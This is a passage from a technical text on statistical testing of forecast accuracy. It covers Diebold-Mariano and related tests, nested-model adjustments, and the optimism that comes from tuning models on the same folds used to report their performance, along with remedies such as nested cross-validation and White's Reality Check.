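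Coroneo and Iacone also found, in simulations of one-period forecasts whose errors were correlated over time, that the original test rejects too often. With 120 test observations and the strongest correlation they tried, it wrongly rejected equal accuracy 13 percent of the time, and more often with 40 observations. The fixed-smoothing tests stayed close to 5 percent at both sample sizes. Brooks and colleagues report that weighting the errors from an expanding window by their precision also brings rejection rates much closer to the intended level.

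The choice of bandwidth, M, can determine whether the result is significant. Shin and Schor tested the survey's estimates of current-quarter output growth against a no-change forecast, again for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version was 2.76, both significant. With M = 9, their software's default for 40 observations, the fixed-b statistic was 2.26, below the 2.64 needed for significance. The fixed-b statistic was significant only when M was 3 or less. An analyst should fix M before looking at the results, because trying several values is another way of searching for significance. For 80 quarters and a horizon of four, the fixed-b test with a bandwidth chosen in advance seems the best default.

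### How many folds a modest gain requires

A correct rate of false rejections does not make a test informative. Suppose one forecast's mean squared error is 10 percent lower than the other's, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 50 percent of the higher mean squared error. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to detect this gain 80 percent of the time, the gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The number of independent folds needed is therefore

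(2.80 × 0.5/0.1)² ≈ 196,

or 49 years of quarterly forecasts, not counting the first estimation window.

Forty independent folds give a standard error of 7.9 percent, so the test detects the gain only 24 percent of the time. At a horizon of four, overlap can reduce 37 folds to the equivalent of 9.6 independent ones, and the chance of detection falls to about 10 percent. Both chances would be lower if the analyst had to estimate the standard deviation. With 40 folds and 80 percent power, the smallest detectable gain is 22 percent.

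Low power also makes significant results misleading. With a standard error of 7.9 percent, an estimated gain must be at least 15 percent to be significant, so if the true gain is 10 percent, every significant estimated gain overstates it by half or more. Reporting a confidence interval partly avoids this problem. An estimated gain of 10 percent would have an interval from roughly −5 to 25 percent, which is more informative than "not significant".

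The assumed standard deviation of 50 percent is, if anything, too low. Suppose the worse forecast equals the better one plus independent noise, and all errors are normal. If the gain is a share δ of the worse forecast's mean squared error, the loss differential, measured relative to that same error, has a variance of 4δ − 2δ². The number of independent folds needed is then 7.85 × (4/δ − 2), which is about 298 for a gain of 10 percent and 141 for a gain of 20 percent. Brooks and colleagues cite Ashley's work as showing that a similar order of magnitude is needed, typically more than 100 test observations.

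In Shin and Schor's simulations, no test was good at detecting small differences in accuracy with only 75 test observations. At a horizon of one, the true differences in their power experiment were about 3 percent of the noise variance. After correction for false rejections, the fixed-b test detected them in 13 percent of samples with 75 test observations and in 81 percent with 1,000. The original test, corrected in the same way, detected them in 9 and 75 percent. Fixed smoothing therefore did not reduce power here.

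### When the coefficients are estimates

Diebold and Mariano took the forecast errors as given, which suits surveys and purchased forecasts. If the forecasts come from fitted models and the analyst wants to compare those models at their true coefficients, errors in the estimated coefficients add to the variance of d̄. Kenneth West calculated this added variance in 1996 for pairs in which neither model contains the other. In the formulas that Clark and McCracken reproduce, it depends on the ratio of test observations to window length. With 40 test observations and a window of 40, the variance due purely to coefficient estimation has a weight of 0.67 for a rolling window, 0.61 for an expanding one and 1 for coefficients estimated only once.

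In the most common case, the analyst fits by least squares and scores by squared error, and can ignore the addition in large samples. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise squared error, and near the minimum small coefficient errors hardly change the expected squared error. The addition may matter when the two criteria differ, for instance when the analyst fits by least squares but scores by absolute error and the noise is skewed.

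### When one model contains the other

Nested models need a different test. If the extra coefficients in the larger model are zero, the two models make identical forecasts at their true coefficients, so every loss differential is zero and so is its variance. With estimated coefficients the differentials are not exactly zero, but DM becomes a ratio of two quantities that both shrink towards zero as the sample grows. *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality* (McCracken, 1999) showed that this ratio does not follow a normal distribution and supplied tables of valid thresholds. Earlier researchers had often used the normal tables, for example to test whether advertising helps to predict consumer spending.

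The average differential is also not centred on zero, even when the larger model's extra coefficients are truly zero. In the regression example with independent normal predictors, suppose the six extra predictors are useless and the noise variance is 1. With windows of 40, the expected squared error is 1.26 for the larger model and 1.05 for the smaller one. A test of whether the larger model is better therefore starts with that model at an expected disadvantage of 0.20.

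Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed removing this disadvantage. Let e₁ be the error of the smaller model, e₂ the error of the larger one, and f₁ and f₂ their forecasts. The adjusted differential is

e₁² − [e₂² − (f₁ − f₂)²].

If the extra coefficients are zero, the larger model's forecast equals the smaller one's plus estimation noise, which raises its expected squared error by the average of (f₁ − f₂)². Subtracting that term from the larger model's squared error makes the expected difference between the two models' squared errors zero. Since e₂ = e₁ + f₁ − f₂, the adjusted difference simplifies to 2e₁(f₂ − f₁). It is positive on average if the larger model moves the forecast in the direction of the smaller model's error.

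Now suppose the six predictors reduce the noise variance from 1.0 to 0.9, as in the original example. With windows of 40, the expected ordinary differential is −0.08, because the larger model still forecasts worse, but the expected adjusted differential is +0.21. A significant Clark-West result is therefore evidence that the extra coefficients are not zero, but the smaller model may still forecast better at that window length. Published studies that report only the adjusted test can easily mislead readers about which model forecasts better.

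McCracken's alternative, which is similar to an ordinary F test, is P times the difference in mean squared error, divided by the larger model's mean squared error. It tends to have more power than the t-type ratio when the test sample is short compared with the first window and there are few extra coefficients. Its thresholds are also non-standard. Both approaches can be unreliable with slow-moving predictors such as interest rates. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2025) offers a test for nested models that remains valid whether the predictors are stationary or persistent.

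### Comparing methods instead of models

In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White changed the hypothesis being tested. They compared forecasting methods, where a method consists of the model, its estimation procedure and the window length. Two methods are equally accurate if they have the same expected loss with coefficients estimated from R observations, where R stays the same regardless of the number of folds.

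Estimation error now never disappears, so nested models keep making different forecasts even if the extra coefficients are zero. The variance of the differential therefore stays positive, and the ordinary DM statistic is valid in large samples. Coroneo and Iacone prove that the fixed-m threshold is also valid in this setting. The analyst also needs no formula for the effect of estimation, so the approach can be used with methods too complicated for West's calculations.

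A Giacomini-White result applies only to the window length tested. On the same forecasts, a Clark-West test may favour the larger model while a Giacomini-White test favours the smaller one, and both results can be correct. The Giacomini-White result is the relevant one if the deployed model will keep the same window length, but neither test directly compares models fitted to all 80 quarters.

The theory also doesn't cover expanding windows, because it assumes a fixed window length and the estimation error of an expanding window shrinks as the sample grows. With folds that use between 40 and 79 quarters, the error shrinks only to a limited extent, so the test may still be a fair approximation, but its hypothesis then concerns an average over several window lengths.

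### The case for comparing models on the full sample

Some econometricians doubt that forecast errors are the right evidence at all when the aim is to choose between models. Diebold makes this case, as do Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is to learn about the models, for example whether a predictor helps to explain the target, and not to score a record of past forecasts.
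2. A test is reliable if it wrongly rejects no more often than intended. Useless predictors improve the fit to past data, but the threshold of an F test rises with their number, so they do not make the test unreliable.
3. Trying many predictors and reporting the best does make the test unreliable. But an analyst can search through out-of-sample results in the same way, and can also search over split dates. Higher thresholds can correct either kind of test.
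4. If both kinds of test are reliable, the one with more power is better. Splitting the sample discards information, and the best procedures use all of it. For nested linear models with normal noise, Diebold points to the F test as the most powerful. Bayesian model comparison also uses the whole sample.

A predictor may pass a full-sample test and fail an out-of-sample test only because the second test has less power. Inoue and Kilian compared the power of the two approaches in large samples, using one persistent predictor and first windows of 30 to 70 percent of the data. The full-sample test had more power in every case. They then let the analyst choose between two predictors and raised the thresholds to allow for the search. The one-sided full-sample t test still had more power in every case, but the two-sided F test sometimes had less power than a test with an expanding window.

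Out-of-sample tests need more observations than a full-sample test to detect the same predictor. Suppose a normally distributed predictor would reduce the mean squared error by 10 percent if its coefficient were known. A full-sample t test detects the predictor with 80 percent power from about 71 independent observations. For the same power, a comparison of squared errors needs 298 folds, as calculated above, even if the coefficient is known. A test of Clark-West differentials needs about 86 folds, plus the observations in the first window. Much of the difference comes from the hypotheses being tested, because it is easier to show that a coefficient is not zero than to show that one series of squared errors has a lower mean than another.

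Full-sample methods can also estimate forecast accuracy. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), in the form Diebold gives, multiplies the mean squared error of the fit by e^(2k/T), where k is the number of coefficients. In the regression example with all 80 quarters, the expected mean squared error of the fit is 0.81 with eight predictors and 0.975 with two. Multiplying these by e^0.2 and e^0.05 respectively gives 0.99 and 1.02, close to the true expected losses of 1.00 and 1.03. This ranks the two models correctly, whereas the rolling window of 40 ranked them wrongly. The difference is small enough that noise could still reverse the ranking in a single sample.

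The Schwarz criterion (SIC) multiplies by T^(k/T) instead, which gives 1.26 and 1.09 and favours the smaller model. In large samples SIC selects the true model if it is among the candidates, but with the 80 observations here, its heavier penalty leads it to select the model that forecasts worse. For linear regressions with stable relations, AIC on the full sample is a better guide to the deployed model than 40 squared errors from half-length windows.

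### When forecast errors are still needed

The assumption of stability is the most open to challenge, but Inoue and Kilian argue that breaks weaken out-of-sample tests more than full-sample tests. If a predictor worked in only part of the sample, a full-sample F test will detect it given enough data, while an out-of-sample test may miss it. They also cite a full-sample test by Rossi that tests for predictability and instability together and has more power than rolling comparisons. But knowing that a predictor worked at some time is little use to a forecaster who needs it to work next year. For example, the American interest-rate gap was a good predictor of output growth before 1985 and a poor one afterwards.

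Diebold accepts the use of forecast errors to study how models performed in particular episodes and why. He adds that such studies should use the figures available at each date, since statistical offices revise most economic data. Inoue and Kilian likewise distinguish between a relation that exists and one that a forecaster could have used at the time, and consider out-of-sample tests well suited to studying the second kind.

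The real-time argument is strongest when forecasting involves steps that a full-sample formula does not cover. AIC adjusts for estimating eight coefficients, but not for choosing those eight from fifty, switching windows after a suspected break or adjusting the result by judgement. Brooks and colleagues, following Diebold, note that penalties for model size do not help if two models have the same number of parameters and an analyst found one of them by searching. A rolling evaluation can repeat all these steps at every origin, provided that they are specified precisely enough.

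Some forecasts cannot be compared with full-sample methods. An F test, a Bayesian comparison and AIC all require a likelihood (a formula for how probable the data are under the model) or at least a count of the model's coefficients. The median answer in a survey has neither, and a random forest or an average of forecasts from several windows has no obvious coefficient count. The Diebold-Mariano test requires only the forecast errors, and Diebold regards comparing such forecasts as its proper use.

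With 80 quarters of data, it therefore makes sense to choose between two simple regressions using full-sample evidence, unless there are signs of a break, and to check the rolling errors for such signs. To compare forecasts from surveys, judgement or flexible algorithms, the analyst has to rely on the loss differentials and accept wide confidence intervals.

### When relative accuracy changes over time

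The average differential can be near zero even when the forecasts differ in accuracy. If one forecast is better for the first 20 quarters and worse by the same amount for the next 20, the Diebold-Mariano test has no power to detect either difference. The simplest remedy is to regress the differentials on something known at the forecast origin, such as whether the data then available showed a recession. Giacomini and White developed this version of the hypothesis, which states that no information available at the origin helps to predict which forecast will do better.

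Such tests reliably detect only large changes in relative accuracy. Suppose the standard deviation of the differential is again 50 percent of the mean squared error, and the analyst compares the first and second halves of 40 independent folds, with the dividing date chosen in advance. For the test to have 80 percent power, one forecast would have to be 22 percent better than the other in the first half and 22 percent worse in the second. If the date is unknown, the change has to be larger.

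Giacomini and Rossi introduced a fluctuation test in 2010 for cases where the dates of a change in relative accuracy are unknown. It averages the loss differentials over a moving window that covers a fixed share of the test sample, and uses the largest absolute average. Averaging over such a window can still hide a short period in which one forecast is more accurate. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) uses much shorter windows, whose share of the test sample shrinks as the sample grows, and derives new thresholds for the largest average.

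Coefficient errors also matter less when the test window is short compared with the estimation sample, and Demetrescu and colleagues prove that in large samples these errors do not affect the new thresholds. An analyst can therefore compare the models behind two sets of forecasts without knowing how the forecasters estimated them. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the test indicated that the survey's forecasts beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions, which are short, and are about as accurate in calmer times.

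The method is less suited to a single short series. Its rule of thumb sets the window to 0.3 × P^0.65, rounded down, where P is the number of differentials. This gives a window of 41 for the 2,000 differentials in one simulation by Demetrescu and colleagues, but only 3 for 40 differentials. The thresholds assume that window averages are roughly normal, which is doubtful for averages of three squared-error differentials, and one extreme quarter would dominate every window that contains it.

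## Tuning a model on the folds that report its performance

The tests in the previous section assume that the analyst chose both forecasts before seeing their errors. But analysts often run the rolling evaluation for many versions of a model, keep the version with the lowest average loss and report that loss as its accuracy. The reported loss is then usually too low, since that version scored best partly because it happened to suit these folds.

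### Why a tuned score is not out of sample

The versions usually differ in a hyperparameter, a setting that the analyst chooses before fitting, such as the number of lags, the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. When the analyst tunes this setting on the folds, it depends on outcomes from after each forecast date. The tuned score is still commonly defended as out of sample, because each forecast's coefficients come only from earlier data. In the running example, with a window of 40 quarters and a horizon of one, the first forecast is for the first quarter of 2016. If the analyst picks the penalty with the lowest average loss over all 40 folds, that forecast depends on outcomes up to the end of 2025, so nobody could have made it in 2015.

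To check whether a forecast is out of sample, the analyst can change the data after its origin and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. If the forecast changes, it was not out of sample. Window length and split date count as settings, so a forecast is also not out of sample if they were chosen using data after its origin.

Picking the setting with the lowest average loss can still be a sensible way to choose a model, but it is a mistake to use the same average to estimate how well the chosen model will forecast.

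### How large the optimism is

Suppose an analyst tries 20 settings that are all equally good, with a true mean squared error of 1. Each average loss has a standard error s of 0.15, and any two averages have a correlation of ρ. The lowest of the 20 averages will be too low by

s√(1 − ρ) × m(N)

in expectation, where N is the number of settings and m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. For N = 20, m is 1.87. The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because shocks that hit all settings equally cancel out, as in any comparison on the same targets.

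The best setting therefore looks 0.28 better than it is if the settings' averages are independent, and 0.09 better if their correlation is 0.9, which is more realistic for versions of one model tested on the same targets.

Li gives a rough ceiling of s√(2 ln N), which holds for normal errors whatever their correlation. It follows in three steps:

1. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error. That sum has an expected value of N exp(t²s²/2).
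2. Taking logarithms, and using the convexity of the exponential, the expected largest error is at most (ln N)/t + ts²/2.
3. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N).

| Settings tried | Optimism, ρ = 0 | Optimism, ρ = 0.9 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of settings, so a search over only five already produces a good part of it. It is also proportional to the standard error, so it is largest for short series. For the running example, a standard error of 0.15 is, if anything, too low. Forty independent squared errors with a mean of 1 give a standard error of 0.22, which raises the optimism for 20 settings to 0.42, or to 0.13 with a correlation of 0.9.

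If the settings differ in quality, the search may also miss the best one. Suppose one of the 20 settings is truly better than the rest by 0.1, and each average has a standard error of 0.15. The best setting comes first only 15 percent of the time if the averages are independent, and about 60 percent of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

Li recommends correcting the reported score for the number of configurations tried. Adding back the figure in the table is a crude way to do this. It requires guessing the correlation, and it overcorrects if one setting is so much better than the others that luck played little part in the choice.

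The short estimation window biases the score in the opposite direction, so the two biases can cancel. In the earlier regression example, a window of 40 overstated the eight-predictor model's loss by 0.13, and selection optimism of the same size would offset that exactly. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the activity of chemicals from their structure, found a point where the two biases cancelled when it varied how much data each fold left out. That point depends on the data, the method and the number of models tried, so an analyst can't rely on the biases cancelling.

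### When one model gets more tuning than its rival

Many comparisons are between a heavily tuned model and a benchmark with no settings to tune, such as a no-change forecast. If the two are equally accurate, the tuned model will appear better by the full amount of the optimism, which is 9 to 28 percent in the example.

A significance test does not remove this advantage. Suppose the benchmark and the 20 settings are equally accurate, and their average losses all have the same variance and the same correlation with one another. A one-sided test of the best-scoring setting against the benchmark, at the 5 percent level, then gives a false positive 34 percent of the time.

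Giving both models 20 settings makes the comparison fairer, but it may still be unfair because the optimism also depends on how much each model's losses differ across settings by chance. If the average losses have a correlation of 0.9 across settings for one model and 0.5 for the other, the search makes the second model look better by 0.20 and the first by only 0.09. Evaluating on the tuning folds therefore tends to favour methods that are sensitive to their settings, although a forecaster with little data needs methods that are less sensitive.

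### Demonstrations from classification

The best-known measurements come from classification, where simulations can generate as many new test cases as required. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) imitated gene-expression studies, which have few patients but thousands of measurements per patient. They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features. None of the features differed between the classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50 percent error rate. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation and compared the lowest cross-validated error with the error on 20,000 new samples.

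The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8 percent for shrunken centroids, a classifier with one setting, and 41.7 percent for a support vector machine with two settings. The true error was 50 percent for both. The gap exceeded 20 percentage points in more than a fifth of the datasets.

Varma and Simon then tuned the first classifier again inside every fold, using only that fold's training data. The estimate rose to 54.2 percent, which is slightly too high. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the data contained no signal to learn, so the number of samples should make no difference. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample makes its class the minority in the training data, which biases the prediction towards the wrong class.

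On real data, the bias is usually smaller but can still change how models rank. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 benchmark datasets and a classifier with only two settings to tune. On every dataset, tuning once on all the data before cross-validation gave a lower error estimate than tuning inside each fold. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where three competing classifiers, all tuned properly, differed by only 0.22 points.

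Tuning can also make the predictions themselves worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale setting for all its inputs to a more general version with a separate scale for each input. The general version includes the simpler one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. It had a better tuning score on 11 of the 13 datasets but a higher test error on 10. On the heart disease data, its tuning score improved by 13 percent, while its test error rose from 16.7 to 22.8 percent.

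They also confirmed that a biased evaluation helps the worst tuning methods most. They tuned one classifier using a few random splits of the data, which gives a very noisy score. When they repeated this tuning for each training set, the classifier ranked poorly. A common shortcut is to tune on only the first five training sets and fix the settings at the median of the chosen values. When they did this, the weakness no longer showed in the results.

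### Evidence from forecasting

Clark (2000), in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, tested the defence of the tuned score. In his simulations the target series depended only on its own previous value. The simulated analyst started with ten useless predictors and repeatedly dropped the least significant one until all the rest were significant at the 10 percent level. At least one useless predictor survived in nearly 70 percent of samples. Clark then used the last 20 of 120 observations to compare the selected model's one-period forecasts with those of an autoregression. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons in which each test wrongly indicated that the surviving predictors improved the forecasts.

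| Test | Search used the first 100 observations | Search used all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mean squared error, t-type | 4.6 | 22.4 |
| Equal mean squared error, F-type | 11.9 | 40.6 |
| Added information, t-type | 8.1 | 30.3 |
| Added information, F-type | 20.2 | 50.6 |

In both columns, the coefficients for every forecast were estimated only from earlier data. The columns differ only in whether the search for predictors used the 20 test outcomes. Using them multiplied the rate of false findings by 2.5 to almost 5. Clark noted that many researchers selected their models on the full sample and then presented the out-of-sample forecasts as a safeguard.

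Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment* (2015) is more reassuring about choosing models by their forecasts of new data. They simulated an analyst who tries every regression with k predictors from a pool of useless ones and keeps the one that improves most on a benchmark with no predictors. With 50 observations, they counted how often the reduction in squared error exceeded the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. When the analyst judged models by their fit to the estimation data, this false-finding rate passed 70 percent for a pool of 25. When the analyst judged them by forecasts of new data, with four predictors per model, the rate reached 5 percent only once the pool had grown to 20 predictors, or 4,845 different models.

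The reason is estimation error. On average, four useless predictors lower the total squared error by 4 on the data used for fitting and raise it by 4 on new data, in units of the noise variance. The threshold for four predictors is a reduction of 9.49, so the new data would have to be very favorable to the model to make up the difference.

This protection works only with standard thresholds, as Hansen and Timmermann point out. Clark's results look worse because they rely on thresholds designed for nested models, which allow for the larger model's expected disadvantage and so remove most of the protection. The protection also applies only to settings that add useless coefficients. Candidates that differ in penalty strength or window length may all have the same expected loss as the benchmark, and then nothing offsets the optimism.

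Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting how well a model fits the estimation data alongside its forecast results. Good forecasts are more likely to be due to luck if the model fits that data poorly.

### Nested tuning

The standard remedy is to repeat the tuning at every forecast origin, using only data from before that origin. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". It is now usually called nested cross-validation. With 20 settings, a window of 40 quarters and a horizon of one, it works as follows:

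1. At the first origin, take quarters 1–40 and ignore everything later.
2. Run a smaller rolling evaluation inside this window. With inner windows of 24 quarters, the first inner fold fits each setting to quarters 1–24 and forecasts quarter 25. The last fits each setting to quarters 16–39 and forecasts quarter 40. This makes 16 inner folds.
3. Choose the setting with the lowest average loss over the 16 folds.
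4. Refit the model with that setting to all 40 quarters and forecast quarter 41. Record the loss.
5. Move the origin forward by a quarter and repeat the whole process, including the search.
6. Average the 40 recorded losses and discard the inner ones.

This takes 12,840 fits, which is feasible for a regression but may not be for a neural network. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, reduce the number of fits by using a single inner test period at the end of the training data. They describe this as common practice even when the outer evaluation has many folds.

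The outer average estimates the loss of the whole procedure, the search followed by the fit, and not the loss of any one setting, since the chosen setting may differ from origin to origin. If the chosen penalty jumps between its extremes from one quarter to the next, the inner folds contain little information about which penalty to use. An analyst should therefore report the chosen settings along with the score.

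Hewamalage and colleagues point out that rolling evaluation adds test observations to later training sets. This is harmless here, because the search uses quarter 41 only from the second origin on, when a real forecaster would also have known it.

Nested tuning corrects the score but does not make the choice of setting reliable. If forecast errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of 16 independent squared errors has a standard error of 0.35. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between settings, a setting whose expected squared error is 0.1 lower than that of 19 others would rank first only about 20 percent of the time. At a horizon of four quarters, the window holds 13 inner folds, which for a random walk provide about as much evidence as five independent folds.

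The chosen setting also suits a model fitted to 24 observations rather than 40. In the earlier regression with two predictors, adding a third that lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.96 raises the expected loss from 1.095 to 1.104 with 24 observations but lowers it from 1.054 to 1.040 with 40. The inner folds would therefore tend to reject a predictor that would improve the outer forecast.

Penalties can have a similar problem, depending on how the software defines them. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty times the sum of the squared coefficients. If the software adds up the squared errors, the best penalty is roughly the same for any sample size. If it averages them, the best penalty is inversely proportional to the sample size, so a value chosen on 24 observations is about 1.7 times too large for a final fit on 40. Multiplying the chosen penalty by 24/40 corrects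 this.

### Other ways to choose settings on a short series

The inner rolling evaluation is one way to choose a setting within a window. The table compares the main options for one-quarter forecasts at the first origin, ignoring observations lost to lags.

| Method | Forecast errors used for the choice | Observations per fit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting fixed in advance | none | 40 | The setting may suit this series badly |
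| Information criterion | none | 40 | Needs a likelihood and a count of coefficients |
| Inner rolling folds | 16 | 24 | Noisy, and favours simple settings |
| Last 25 percent of the window | 10 | about 30 | Noisier still, and depends on recent conditions |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 40 | 32 | Unreliable if the model's errors are autocorrelated |
| Average over settings | none | 40 | Very poor settings spoil the average |

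All of these are free of selection optimism if the analyst applies them separately at each origin or decides on them before seeing any errors. Five-fold cross-validation inside the window trains on quarters that come after some of its test quarters, but every quarter it uses precedes the outer origin.

The most extensive comparison in macroeconomics favours methods that use the whole window. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, forecast five American monthly series, including inflation and unemployment, at horizons from one month to two years. They made 456 forecasts per horizon from 1980 to 2017 with an expanding window and chose new settings every two years. For autoregressions and factor models, they compared four ways of choosing settings: the information criteria AIC and BIC, five-fold cross-validation, and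 a test on the last 25 percent of the window.

Compared with BIC, five-fold cross-validation lowered the share of variance that the forecasts explained by 0.04 percentage points, AIC lowered it by 0.5, and testing on the last 25 percent of the data lowered it by 1.4. The standard error of these averages was 0.8, so none of the differences was significant across all the models together. However, testing on the last 25 percent was significantly worse than BIC both for models that used only the target's own past and for those that used many other series. The choice of model had a much larger effect, as nonlinear methods raised the share of variance explained by as much as 23 points.

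Recessions explain much of why testing on the last 25 percent of the window did worse. Smaller models tended to do better in expansions and larger ones in recessions, so settings chosen on recent calm months worked badly in a downturn. Cross-validation over the whole window averages over both conditions. Even the first window in this study covered about 240 months, which left about 60 for choosing the settings. A window of 40 quarters leaves only 10, so the disadvantage is probably larger. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that their main results also held for quarterly American data.

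For linear regressions on 80 quarters of data, recomputing an information criterion at each forecast origin seems the best default. It needs no inner folds and does about as well as cross-validation when the relations between variables are stable. For methods without a usable criterion, such as random forests, five-fold cross-validation inside each window gives a less noisy choice of tuning parameters than inner rolling folds.

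Cawley and Talbot suggest that the best approach with very small datasets is to avoid choosing settings, either by averaging over them in a Bayesian model or by using a method that already combines many models. They also suggest tuning fewer settings and stopping the search early. In one of their experiments, with 64 training samples, the tuning score kept improving for all 100 steps of the search, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

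Averaging the forecasts from all settings gives a lower squared error than the settings have on average, on every fold where they disagree. This is because, for any outcome, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average forecast. If 20 settings have errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between their squared errors, the average forecast has an expected squared error of 0.95. This is a real gain of 5 percent, unlike the 9 percent gain from reporting the best of the 20. The analyst still has to leave out absurd settings beforehand.

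A final option is to tune freely on the early data and keep the last stretch untouched for a single test. In the running example, the analyst could tune on quarters 1–60 and test on quarters 61–80. The test is free of selection bias, but its average squared error has a standard error of about 32 percent even if the errors are independent. In Clark's simulations with 20 test observations, when the search had found exactly the right model, with one useful predictor, the t-type test of equal accuracy detected the predictor's benefit in only 21 percent of samples. The most powerful of the four tests detected it in 61 percent, but it also had the highest rate of false findings.

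An untouched period is also good for only one test, because an analyst who dislikes the result, revises the model and tests again has started to tune on that period. Nested tuning makes better use of a short series, because every forecast origin from quarter 40 on provides a valid test.

### Testing the best of many models against a benchmark

Sometimes the analyst has already scored every candidate on the same folds and wants to know whether the best one really beats a benchmark. Halbert White proposed a test for this, which White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls the Reality Check. Its null hypothesis is that even the best candidate has no lower expected loss than the benchmark. It works as follows:

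1. For each candidate, compute the loss differential in every fold as the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's. Average these over the P folds.
2. Take the largest average and multiply it by √P. This is the test statistic.
3. Draw an artificial evaluation sample by joining blocks of consecutive folds, with random starting points and random lengths. Use the same folds for every candidate, which keeps the correlation between candidates.
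4. Compute each candidate's average in the artificial sample, subtract its original average, and again take the largest result times √P.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics that exceed the real one.

The subtraction in step 4 makes every candidate exactly as good as the benchmark, the case where a false finding is most likely. Once the analyst has the candidates' forecast errors, the models need no refitting, so testing even thousands of them takes little computing time.

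In the example with 20 settings and equal correlations, the best setting has to beat the benchmark by about 2.65 standard errors, instead of 1.64, to be significant at the 5 percent level. A simpler rule, which Clark credits to Michael Lovell, divides the significance level by the number of candidates. This gives a slightly higher threshold of 2.81 because it doesn't account for the correlation between candidates.

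The higher threshold makes a real advantage harder to detect. If one of the settings has an advantage that an ordinary one-sided test would detect 80 percent of the time, its estimated advantage exceeds 2.65 standard errors only 44 percent of the time. Adding 80 hopeless candidates raises the threshold to about 3.05 and lowers the detection rate to 29 percent, because the Reality Check treats them all as if they might be as good as the benchmark. nm.dev's *On White's 2000 Reality Check* (2011) describes this loss of power from irrelevant models and refers readers to Peter Hansen, who published a modified test in 2005.

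Hansen's test of superior predictive ability divides each candidate's average by its standard error, so that one very erratic candidate can't dominate the comparison. It also nearly removes the influence of candidates that score more than √(2 ln ln P) standard errors worse than the benchmark. With P = 40 folds, this cut-off is 1.6 standard errors, or a score about 0.11 worse than the benchmark in the example.

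The model confidence set, which Hansen and two co-authors published in 2011, needs no benchmark. The procedure tests whether all candidates are equally accurate, removes the worst one if the test rejects equal accuracy, and repeats until the test no longer rejects it. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied the procedure to their 456 monthly forecasts. For industrial production, the set contained fewer models in recessions, when the differences in accuracy were larger.

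With few folds, the set of remaining models will usually be large. For the 20 settings with a correlation of 0.9, the version based on the biggest gap between any two models would remove one only if the best and worst average losses differed by at least about 0.24. If 18 of 20 models remain, the analyst has learned mainly that the sample is too short to separate them.

All three methods rely on large samples. If models have estimated coefficients, White's proof requires the evaluation sample, of length P, to become small relative to the estimation window, of length R, so that (P/R) ln ln R approaches zero. With 40 quarters in each, it is 1.3. The condition is weaker for models that the analyst both fits and scores by squared error. Corradi and Swanson (2011) review resampling methods that allow for estimation error with expanding windows, but these too are justified only for large samples.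 Resampling is also crude on a short series. If blocks are four quarters long on average, each artificial sample of 40 folds consists of about ten blocks, and a single extreme quarter may appear in it several times or not at all.

A significant result also does not show how large the advantage is. Even if the best candidate truly beats the benchmark, its average loss still underestimates its future loss. With 80 quarters, it is therefore better to compare two or three candidates chosen in advance than to search widely and then test the best.

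### Repeated looks at the same history

Nested tuning accounts only for the choices that the program makes. Suppose an analyst runs a nested evaluation, dislikes the score, adds a predictor, and runs it again. After 20 rounds, the analyst has tried 20 procedures on the same outer folds, and the lowest score is optimistic in the same way as the lowest score among 20 tuned settings. The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the procedure beforehand, or can at least keep the forecast errors from every version so that a Reality Check can include them all.

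Other researchers' searches are harder to count. White observes that a time series usually has only one history, so researchers have little choice but to reuse it. Including others' attempts in the Reality Check would require their forecast errors, which nobody has for models that failed and went unpublished. White compares the problem to a swindle in which someone sends half the readers of a newsletter a prediction that the market will rise and the other half a prediction that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. After several rounds, the remaining readers have seen only correct predictions.

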